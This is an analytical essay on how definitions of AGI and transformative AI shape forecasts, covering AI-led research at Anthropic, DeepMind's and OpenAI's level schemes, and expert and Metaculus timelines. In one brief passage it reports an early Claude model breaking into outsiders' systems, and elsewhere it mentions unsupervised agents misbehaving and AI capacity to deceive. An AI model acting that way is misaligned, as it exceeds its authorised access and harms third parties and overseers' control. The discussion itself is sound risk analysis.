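Sarma and colleagues describe a model of this process by Tom Davidson. It combines the rate at which AI can replace researchers with falling hardware costs and more efficient training. Under a wide range of assumptions, AI takes a few years to go from slightly speeding up research to being able to replace every human researcher. This result depends largely on how fast Davidson assumes automation will happen, so the model is more useful for showing where people disagree than for deciding who is right.

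### How much AI research AI already does

The abilities needed for research have improved quickly. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). But as the company points out, public tests can't show whether AI is speeding up the development of AI, because that requires evidence from inside AI companies.

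Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

The estimate uses a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI, as explained in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). At level 0, AI plays no part in a task. At level 3, AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it finds the problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without a person. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

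Anthropic used internal records, such as Slack messages, to find out what its staff were working on. In July it sampled 20 percent of activity each week, and an agent based on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* (2026). If people had moved on to entirely new kinds of work as Claude took over the old ones, the index might have exaggerated Claude's share of the total, so the company also compared the work with a set of tasks from January. It found no increase in entirely new tasks done by people.

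The increase from under 1 percent to 26 percent is too large to dismiss, but the exact figure is uncertain because Anthropic calls the index a prototype and used its own model to do the classifying. The share of tasks also doesn't measure how important those tasks are. Claude could lead hundreds of routine jobs while people made the few decisions that determined how good the next model was.

The choice of level also matters a great deal. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic is well past that threshold if collaboration with AI counts as substantial automation, and about halfway to it if AI has to lead the research.

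The index does not measure speed either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to, and Zvi Mowshowitz summarises its conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3 times the old pace, what used to be a year's progress takes about nine months, and at 3 times it takes four. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

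METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is the most important finding for the feedback loop and the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could help other developers move faster. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

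Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full automation less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. There is not yet enough data to support this extrapolation. A one-time gain from giving every researcher good coding agents could also double the pace of progress. To distinguish that from a self-reinforcing loop, researchers would need to see AI increase the pace repeatedly.

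### From ability to effect

Even if AI research does accelerate and a company builds a system that can do most jobs, the rest of the world won't change immediately. Sarma and colleagues divide what has to happen next into three stages.

1. The capability exists. A system can do something for the first time, probably inside the company that built it, and even the company may have trouble proving it with tests.
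2. People deploy it. The capability becomes part of widely used products and working routines, but its broad effects have not appeared.
3. Society begins to change. The effects on productivity, employment, national security or relations between countries become large enough to measure.

These stages can be far apart. In American manufacturing, productivity rose across the sector two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. A factory that replaced its steam engine with one big electric motor gained little, because belts and shafts still carried the power to every machine. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the flow of work, which often required a new building.

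In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" technologies despite their enormous effects. They distinguish inventing a method from building useful products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations learning to use those products. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan gives the timescale for transformative effects as "over decades".

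A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system has to connect it to patient records, find out where it fails, retrain doctors and settle who is liable for mistakes. Insurers and regulators may each want their own evidence. A better model next year would shorten few of these steps and might require the hospital to repeat some. If most of the economy resembles the hospital, rapid progress in AI research will do little to make transformative AI arrive sooner.

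Several facts suggest that AI will spread faster than electricity did. Companies can deliver software over existing networks without rewiring a building, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Spending on AI is also growing quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the following three months. Companies with annual revenue above $1 billion very rarely even double it in a year.

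Revenue shows that customers are buying AI, which is good evidence for Sarma and colleagues' second stage but weak evidence for the third. Revenue of forty billion dollars is less than 0.05 percent of world output. Even if it tripled every year, which no company of that size has managed for long, it would take about five years to approach a tenth of today's world output. Sales may understate how much customers benefit, but they don't show that customers have reorganised their work around AI.

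The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI could spread faster within the AI industry than elsewhere. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argued in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would probably delay adoption within the industry by no more than a couple of years. AI companies are keen on new technology and face few of the rules that apply to hospitals. They are already automating their own research as fast as they can, and if a supplier is slow to automate, they can try to do its work themselves.

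Cotra's proposed milestone, a "self-sufficient AI population", includes this industrial build-out. It would consist of AI systems and the robots, power stations and chip factories needed to keep making copies of themselves if every human died. AI capable of running the whole supply chain wouldn't qualify until people had put it in charge of enough of that chain. The milestone therefore depends on deployment in one group of industries rather than across society.

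Cotra's argument is most convincing for software, where Anthropic's index suggests that adoption took months, and less convincing for chip factories and power stations, which take years to build even when rushed. She calls the length of the delay an open research problem.

Automating AI research would bring new capabilities sooner, but most of their benefits would still depend on adoption by hospitals, law firms and government departments. Sarma and colleagues suggest that sufficiently capable AI might speed up adoption by helping with its own deployment. An agent that could connect itself to the hospital's records, test itself on old cases and train the staff would remove some of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on, although the regulator would still want five years of patient data.

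The blogger oliviahelens makes a related objection in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. Even if AI's first effects are gradual, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. This is correct, and we could infer little about the next ten years from two years of slow productivity growth. But Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why the effects should be gradual, and a critic has to show that those causes will weaken. The two sides most need to find out whether AI can redesign the workplaces that adopt it, as electric motors could not, and whether people will let it.

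### Recognising a transformation

The main weakness of defining transformative AI by its effects is that people can confirm the effects only after they happen. Two of Karnofsky's three conditions require a technology to be the main driver of a historic transition, which historians can't judge while the transition is still under way. The test of practically irreversible change has the same problem, since nobody can tell whether a change can be undone until it has happened.

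Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone partly avoid this by defining each degree by an AI technology's potential to cause the change. People can then apply the label in advance, but they lose the advantage of a definition based on observable effects. Experts who disagree about whether a new model has the potential to transform society have no agreed test to settle the matter.

Growth figures are available sooner than historians' judgments, but they still describe the past, and they can mislead because output may jump when a country recovers from a war or a slump. The Metaculus question about a 25 percent increase deals with this by requiring output to exceed that of every previous year. It doesn't require proof that AI caused the increase, which could be difficult to establish. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no agreement that any single technology, even steam power, had by itself caused a change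 as large as the industrial revolution.

There may be no single moment when AI becomes transformative. Genewein and colleagues suggest that continued AI progress could bring a series of transformations in different fields. People living through them might adjust to each and keep waiting for a single, larger transformation.

An economist who studied American factories 15 years after the first electric motors were installed would have found little effect on productivity, and could not have told from those figures whether the motors were about to transform manufacturing or never would. Anyone who has to act on AI before the evidence is complete therefore needs earlier signs, such as the share of AI research that AI leads, and has to accept that these may be false alarms.

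## Whether the three levels form one sequence

People usually list powerful tools first, autonomous agents second and transformative AI third. This order roughly describes what has happened so far, but several cases don't fit it. If each level required the one before it, a government that saw no capable agents could rule out a transformation for the time being, and the arrival of agents would give the early warning of one that growth figures can't.

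### Cases that don't fit

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had tried. For most of them OpenAI gave the model a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), and the average solution took about three hours of computing. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026) mentions a few exceptions, including a result on the Riemann zeta function. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that a person who had proved that result would have won an instant Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics.

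The model had enormous ability but little autonomy. OpenAI chose the problems, and its staff decided what to publish and when. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) calls the systems "agents" and "autonomous mathematicians". These labels are partly right, since nobody guided the model while it worked, but its work ended in a manuscript, which had no effect until people used it. Such results didn't always require elaborate software around the model either. In August, two public models, Sol and Fable, proved the existence of non-sofic groups, a central open question in group theory, in their ordinary chat interfaces, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

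A computer worm is nearly the opposite. In 1988 a graduate student at Cornell University released a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the early internet. It spread much more aggressively than he had intended and slowed thousands of computers to a crawl, and he could not call it back. The worm could do almost nothing except copy itself, and it could not invent a new way to spread once administrators closed the security holes it used.

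The worm acted without supervision, but it doesn't quite count as an autonomous agent because it made no plans. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) allows for such systems by scoring autonomy and planning separately. At its lowest level, fixed automation scores at least 0.95 out of 1 for autonomy on scripted work and about zero for planning. The next level, for agents built on language models, requires only 0.5 for autonomy, though on less scripted tasks, so a system can move up a level while its autonomy score falls.

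Real agents don't need the best models either. Osmond and Jego (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap* that a state-of-the-art model has no agency if people use it only to produce text in one go, while a smaller, older model has a lot of agency if it runs in a loop and has permission to change a database.

Whether a transformation requires agents depends on how it happens. Karnofsky's condition about jobs requires AI that can do most of the world's work without help, so the AI must at least be able to act as an agent. His condition about surveillance does not require this ability, because officials could use the AI purely as a tool.

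AI might also transform the world before many people can use it. A company could automate its own research, make a discovery with enormous consequences, and never sell the AI that made it. On a small scale, the mathematics model had effects before its release. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes the model producing proofs "behind closed doors" while mathematicians debated the future of their field. But the proofs changed mathematics only once outsiders could read them. Similarly, the company would have to release something its research had produced, such as a drug, a weapon or a better model, to transform the world.

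A highly capable AI system can also have little effect on society. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains that generality alone does not bring broad societal change. A technology must also keep improving, spread throughout the economy and lead to complementary inventions.

One model can be at several levels at once because, as Feng and colleagues argue, developers choose how much autonomy to give it. A bank might let a model answer customers' questions, draft letters for a clerk to approve, and block suspicious payments by itself. It therefore makes little sense to assign the model a level without specifying which job it is doing.

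### Three axes

These cases are easier to describe on three separate axes. Ability is what a system can do in a test, autonomy is how much it does without human involvement in a particular use, and effect is how much the world changes as a result. The placements below are rough judgements.

| Case | Ability | Autonomy | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Very high in mathematics | Low | Large in mathematics, small elsewhere so far |
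| The 1988 worm | Very low | High | Thousands of disrupted computers |
| An old model that can change a company's database | Moderate | High | Mostly limited to the company and its customers |
| Surveillance AI that reports to officials | High at reading and sorting | Low | Possibly transformative |
| AI that automates research inside one company | Very high | High | Possibly transformative |

If each axis is rated low or high, there are eight combinations. A sequence that raises ability first, autonomy second and effect third includes only four of them. The worm and the surveillance state are two of the four it leaves out. Swarms of cheap armed drones could be a third, with high autonomy and a great effect but limited ability. The last, a great effect with low ability and low autonomy, is hard to illustrate with AI.

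Still, the three levels follow the most common path through these combinations. People trust better systems with more of the work, companies save money by removing approvals, and work that no longer waits for a person's approval can spread faster. But this is only a tendency, since a hospital may require a doctor's signature however good the AI becomes, and a careless company may remove approvals long before its system is reliable enough.

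Osmond and Jego would object to putting autonomy on an axis. They argue that it is a change of structure, from a model that answers once to one that acts, observes the result and acts again, rather than a "slider". Hastings-Woodhouse (2024), in *Why You Should Care About AI Agents*, argues instead that agency exists on a spectrum and that there may be no distinct point at which tools become agents. Both views are partly right. A system either runs in such a loop or it doesn't, but those that do vary in what they can do, from searching a database to deleting it, and in how long they can run without approval, from a few steps to a whole night.

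### DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's best-known scheme separates ability from autonomy. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, examined nine definitions of AGI and drew up six principles for a better one:

1. It should concern what a system can do, not how the system does it.
2. It should include both performance (how well a system does a task) and generality (how many kinds of task it can do).
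3. It should cover intellectual tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not require physical ones.
4. It should require only the potential to do the work, because deployment also depends on laws and social acceptance.
5. The tests should resemble real tasks that people value.
6. It should mark stages along the way instead of a single end point.

The scheme has six levels of performance, each covering both narrow and general systems. The examples date from the original paper, but the name of level 4 comes from a later version; it was originally "Virtuoso".

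| Performance | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
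| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet; this would be artificial superintelligence |

"Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question, so a system's written English is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT wrote short essays at the Competent level but was only an Emerging AGI, because it did worse on most other tasks. Morris and colleagues think that many older definitions of AGI fit the Competent level best, while the one in OpenAI's charter is closer to Exceptional.

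They did not say which tasks a general system must do or what share of them it must pass. Anyone using the levels has to decide both, and the choice could move a system up or down. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also criticises the scheme for not fully specifying how human percentiles map onto its levels. The paper notes that there is no established procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests, and that both remain tied to DeepMind, which has its own models to rate.

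Autonomy has a separate scale. Each level on that scale has an ability that would probably "unlock" it, meaning that people could then successfully use AI at that level.

| Autonomy | Who does what | Likely to unlock it | Examples of added risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Nothing needed | None |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and uses AI for routine parts | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills |
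| 2: Consultant | AI does a substantial part, but only when asked | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust, targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | A person and AI work as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Emotional attachment to AI, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, and a person guides it or does some of the work | Expert AGI | Mass job losses |
| 5: Agent | AI works fully autonomously | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

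Greater AI capability makes these levels possible but does not determine which one people choose. Morris and colleagues give the example of cars. Even when fully self-driving cars are common, people may still want to drive themselves to teach a learner, take a driving test, enjoy driving, or cope with weather that interferes with the sensors.

The scale works less well at the top. Morris and colleagues assume that a level-5 agent can act in line with people's wishes without constant oversight and knows when to consult them. An agent that runs unsupervised and behaves badly therefore has no obvious place on the scale. The table describes when full autonomy would work well, but developers have often let agents work unsupervised for hours without waiting for Exceptional AGI.

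### What the cognitive framework adds

DeepMind returned to the missing list of tasks in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

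To rate a system, examiners would follow three steps.

1. They test it on a wide range of tasks for each faculty, using questions that the developers have not seen and that an independent body has checked.
2. They give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. They calculate the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty and plot the ten results as a profile.

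A profile shows uneven abilities that a single level hides. A system might beat 95 percent of people at reasoning but only 20 percent at learning, and an employer who saw those scores would have reason not to expect it to pick up a new job quickly. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

The comparison group has also changed from skilled people to adults in general, which makes the standard much easier to meet for abilities that take years of specialist training. A chess program that beats 99 percent of adults might lose to most members of a chess club, and so rate below Competent against skilled players.

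The framework is still a proposal. Its published profiles are of hypothetical systems, and good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. It also has no scale of autonomy. The faculties include setting goals and planning, which an agent needs, but we could not tell from a high score whether anyone had let the system act. Burnell and colleagues leave a system's propensities, such as its willingness to take risks, for separate study. But the faculties include the ability to deceive and persuade, so a system whose score rises could become more dangerous as well as more useful, depending on how it tends to use those abilities.

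### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI's scheme is a single sequence. According to a 2024 Bloomberg report, its five stages are chatbots, reasoners (which solve problems about as well as people), agents, innovators (which help invent things) and organisations (which do the work of a whole organisation). Hastings-Woodhouse writes that OpenAI defined agents as systems that can complete multi-day tasks for their users.

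The first two stages measure ability, the third adds autonomy, and the last two describe increasingly ambitious kinds of work, so the stages can't show which of these has changed. In October 2026, OpenAI's model made discoveries worthy of the fourth stage while working mostly from single prompts, without the freedom to act that the third stage implies. OpenAI's order therefore fails as a list of requirements, but it still holds up as a forecast because useful agents arrived before the wave of mathematical discoveries.

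| Scheme | What it tracks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Ability and, separately, autonomy | Effect |
| DeepMind's cognitive framework | Ability, in ten parts | Autonomy, propensities and effect |
| OpenAI's five stages | Ability at first, then a mixture of ability and autonomy | Effect, and which of the other two has changed |
| Feng and colleagues' user roles | Autonomy | Ability and effect |
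| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's degrees | Effect | Autonomy, and most of ability |
| RAND's three stages | One ability on its way to an effect | Autonomy |

### Whether to keep the ladder

A simple sequence of levels is easy for legislators and journalists to remember, and it gives people who disagree about AGI something more precise to discuss. Morris and colleagues point to the standard levels of driving automation, which made it easier to discuss progress and policy for self-driving cars clearly. They also hope that levels will draw policymakers' attention to risks that come before AGI, which could be overlooked if AGI were the only milestone.

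The order of the levels has also been a good guide to what comes next. When Hastings-Woodhouse was writing in December 2024, chatbots were widely used and OpenAI had not released a product that it marketed as an agent. Agents did come next, partly because the improvements that made chatbots better also made agents possible.

The comparison with cars has a weakness, though, because general-purpose AI has no single job. Every car on the driving scale does the same job, so a single scale can describe how much of it the driver has handed over. For general-purpose AI, a high level could mean that a system does harder work, does the same work with less supervision, or both.

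A more serious problem is that treating the levels as a sequence can suggest that danger begins only at the next level. Criminals can misuse a tool that never acts by itself, and they don't stop when agents arrive. Morris and colleagues list misalignment as a risk of level-5 autonomy, which they expect Exceptional AGI or superintelligence to make possible. Yet an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems in January 2026, while still far from the 99th percentile on most tasks. The damage was limited, so the worst risks may still depend on much greater ability, but anyone who waited for that level before looking for misalignment would have missed this warning.

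Osmond and Jego describe how the same mistake could get into law. If regulators reserve the term "agentic AI" for level 4 or 5 systems, the rules won't cover a level 3 agent, even though it already plans and carries out many steps with outside software. Its developer would also have a reason to keep its official classification at level 3.

The sequence of three levels is good enough for explaining where AI has been heading, but it is a poor guide to which systems need attention now, because a system can move up a level without becoming more capable. For example, a company could give an existing chatbot access to the company's email and bank account. The model would get the same score on every test of ability, but it could now send the company's money to the wrong person.

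## How the chosen definition moves the forecast date

Because a system can be very capable but have little autonomy or effect, anyone who forecasts "advanced AI" has to say which event they mean. Changing the definition can move the forecast date by anything from a few months to decades. In the clearest measurement of this, AI researchers gave dates 69 years apart for two events that sound almost the same.

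### One survey, two dates

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues the year before. The results appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question, answered by 1,714 people, was about high-level machine intelligence, which arrives "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another, answered by 774, was about full automation of labour, which arrives once it is feasible to build machines that do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

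The combined forecast for the first event gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. For the second event, the years were 2037 and 2116.

These answers are hard to reconcile. A barrister's occupation consists of tasks such as reading, drafting and arguing, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do the barrister's job as well. The gap also doesn't measure how long employers would take to adopt the machines, because both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. They assigned the questions at random, so the gap doesn't show that any one person was inconsistent.

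The questions also differed in other ways. Only the tasks question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupations question, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about physical work such as surgery may have made full automation seem further away. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that some people may have had physical work in mind for occupations but not for tasks, or may have thought about adoption despite the instruction not to. The jobs that respondents most often named as among the last were in computing and mathematics, two of the fields in which AI has since advanced fastest.

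The forecast date also depended on how the question was asked, even for the same milestone. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a milestone, and the other half gave their probabilities for a few fixed years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50 percent point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

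Who replied to the survey affects the forecast date much less than the chosen definition does. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, says in its *FAQ* that it contacted about 20,000 researchers, paid those who took part and kept the invitation vague, and that 15 percent responded. Researchers with first degrees from Asia were somewhat less likely to reply and expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years sooner than the rest, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

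AI Impacts ran a newer edition of the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, as Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. This edition uses answers from 1,580 researchers.

| Survey | 50 percent chance for every task | 50 percent chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
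| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Both dates have moved much earlier since 2022, but the gap between them is still longer than most careers. The newest answers were 21 months old when they were published. AI Impacts also thinks researchers at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues it draws on.

The answers about particular tasks give some idea of how far to trust these dates. In 2023, respondents expected AI to take another 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. OpenAI released its mathematical results three years later. One bad miss doesn't discredit the whole survey, but this one was about the respondents' own technology and a skill close to their work.

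### What RAND's summary gets wrong

People who rely on summaries of the survey can easily misread the gap. Sarma and colleagues, in their RAND study, define high-level machine intelligence in two ways. The first definition, which matches the survey, is machines that outperform people at every task. The second, which they credit to Müller and Bostrom's older survey, is systems that match or beat a typical person in most professions. They use this second, easier-to-meet definition when they explain the 69-year gap, although Grace and colleagues never asked about it. A machine could meet it and still be worse than the best surgeons, and worse than anyone at a few jobs.

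They also write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's wording rules this out. A reader who accepts this mistake will take the gap as the surveyed researchers' estimate of how long society needs to put AI to work, but the researchers were not asked for that estimate.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, treats the two questions as different wordings of the same question. He gives them equal weight and takes the median of the individual forecasts instead of the mean. For the 2023 survey, this gives a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. He is only moderately confident that merging the questions is an improvement, but he has a practical reason for it. He checked 20 papers that cite the survey and found that seven reported at least one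 of the two dates. Six of those gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and one gave both.

Merging them does hide how divided the researchers were. When Adamczewski looked at their estimates of the chance that every occupation would be automated by 2080 or 2100, he found one large cluster near zero and another near certainty, so an average of the two describes hardly anyone. The original method also produces some strange long-range numbers, such as a forecast for occupations that doesn't reach 80 percent until 2843.

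### Metaculus's two kinds of AGI

Metaculus hosts two main forecasting questions about AGI, one for a "weakly general" system and one for a "general" system. Both require a single system to pass a set of tests. The table gives the tests as Metaculus set them when it opened the questions in 2020, and the forecasts as of 26 October 2026.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with expert questioners, including images and sound |
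| Knowledge and reasoning | Resolve ambiguous pronouns with 90 percent accuracy, and reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics part of the SAT | Average 90 percent on exam questions from dozens of subjects, with at least 75 percent in each |
| Programming | None | Solve 90 percent of a set of interview-level problems at the first attempt |
| Learning and physical skill | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from under 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from its instructions |
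| Median date | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| Middle half of the forecast | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The median forecasts for the two questions are a little over three years apart. The harder question adds programming and tougher exams, but it is also the only one that requires a robot, so the model car task could account for much of the difference. Neither question requires that the system hold a job or that anyone buy it.

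The forecast put a 25% probability on weakly general AI arriving before 23 September 2026, a month before the snapshot. Some forecasters evidently thought that a system had already qualified, or hadn't updated their predictions.

The same page has a forecast of 28 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Medians don't add up exactly, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. But the result makes some sense if the forecasters think an AI could surpass everyone intellectually before it can assemble a model car.

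Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus median forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They suspect that questions on forecasting sites give earlier dates than surveys do, because the sites need criteria that somebody can check, and such criteria tend to be narrower than what people mean by AGI.

### A stricter test gives a later date

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel uses a much more demanding definition of AGI. The system must be commercially available and cost at most five times as much as the human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform 90 percent of human professionals on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The experts forecast when more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026)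 reports their answers from April and May 2026.

The median expert gave 2050, but that date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave only an 80 percent chance. To remove the assumption, multiply the two probabilities:

chance by 2050 = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

For the overall chance to be 50 percent, the conditional chance must be 62.5 percent (0.50 / 0.80). The experts' conditional forecast was 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, so a straight line between those points reaches 62.5 percent in about 2058. This is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers, but an assumption that a headline would leave out changes the date by about eight years.

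The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 24 percent chance that AI would be a "technology of the millennium", comparable to agriculture, and an 11 percent chance that it would be bigger still. Together, that is a 35 percent chance of something close to transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense, while the same calculation as above gives only a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is loose, because the first figure is a mean and the second comes from medians, but it suggests that some of these experts expected a transformation before AI could meet such a demanding definition of AGI.

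These forecasts may already underestimate the pace of progress. The median expert predicted that the longest 80 percent time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours. METR reported a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

### Milestones on a fast trend

Eli Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP, the host asks him why he and his co-authors predicted superhuman AI in 2027. Lifland first asks what the host means by superhuman, because the answer depends on the milestone. When they began writing the scenario, his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027, but Lifland thinks Kokotajlo's median for superintelligence may have been 2030.

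The AI Futures Project avoids the word AGI for most purposes and forecasts three narrower milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the first two, and Lifland explains the third in the interview.

- With an Automated Coder, an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
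- Superintelligence is much better than the best people at every cognitive task.

All three concern what AI can do. The company doesn't have to lay anyone off, and nobody outside it has to use the system.

The group used to forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder mainly from METR's time horizons, but nobody knows how long a horizon such a system would need. Early in 2026, after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80 percent horizon from three years of work to one. He also thought that horizons were doubling every four months. Tripling takes about 1.6 doublings, so on that trend the change made the milestone only about six months earlier.

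In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model tracks uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds. If this quantity doubles at a steady rate, the waiting time is

months = d × log₂((R − 1) / (U − 1))

where U is the uplift now, R is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's estimates were 2 for U, 20 for R and 5 for d. The part that AI adds therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

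If the definition required an uplift of 40 instead, the added part would have to reach 39, which takes 5.29 doublings, or about 26 months. Doubling the requirement delays the milestone by only five months. The other inputs can shift the date much more.

| What changes | Months from August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (U = 2, R = 20, d = 5) | 21 |
| The requirement rises to 40 | 26 |
| The requirement rises to 80 | 32 |
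| Uplift today is 4 | 13 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 |
| Uplift doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| Uplift doubles every 10 months | 42 |

Kokotajlo had evidence for very different values of today's uplift. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In a survey at Anthropic in April 2026, employees put it at 4 on average, but they may well have overestimated it. The lowest and highest of these figures give forecast dates more than two and a half years apart, so measuring uplift properly would improve the forecast more than refining the definition would.

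The group also dated the milestone from the leading AI company's revenue, and the three methods gave similar results. This made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forecasters chose the inputs themselves and admit that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose his own numbers for it.

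New evidence soon moved the dates further than any of these definitions would have. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in November to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. They calculated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even in the most aggressive of their August forecasts, an effect that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance. They all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. A company with this system would rather lose all its human researchers than give up AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give top-expert-dominating AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

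These two milestones are close together because the forecasters expect the first to help produce the second. In *AI 2027*, the step from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year.

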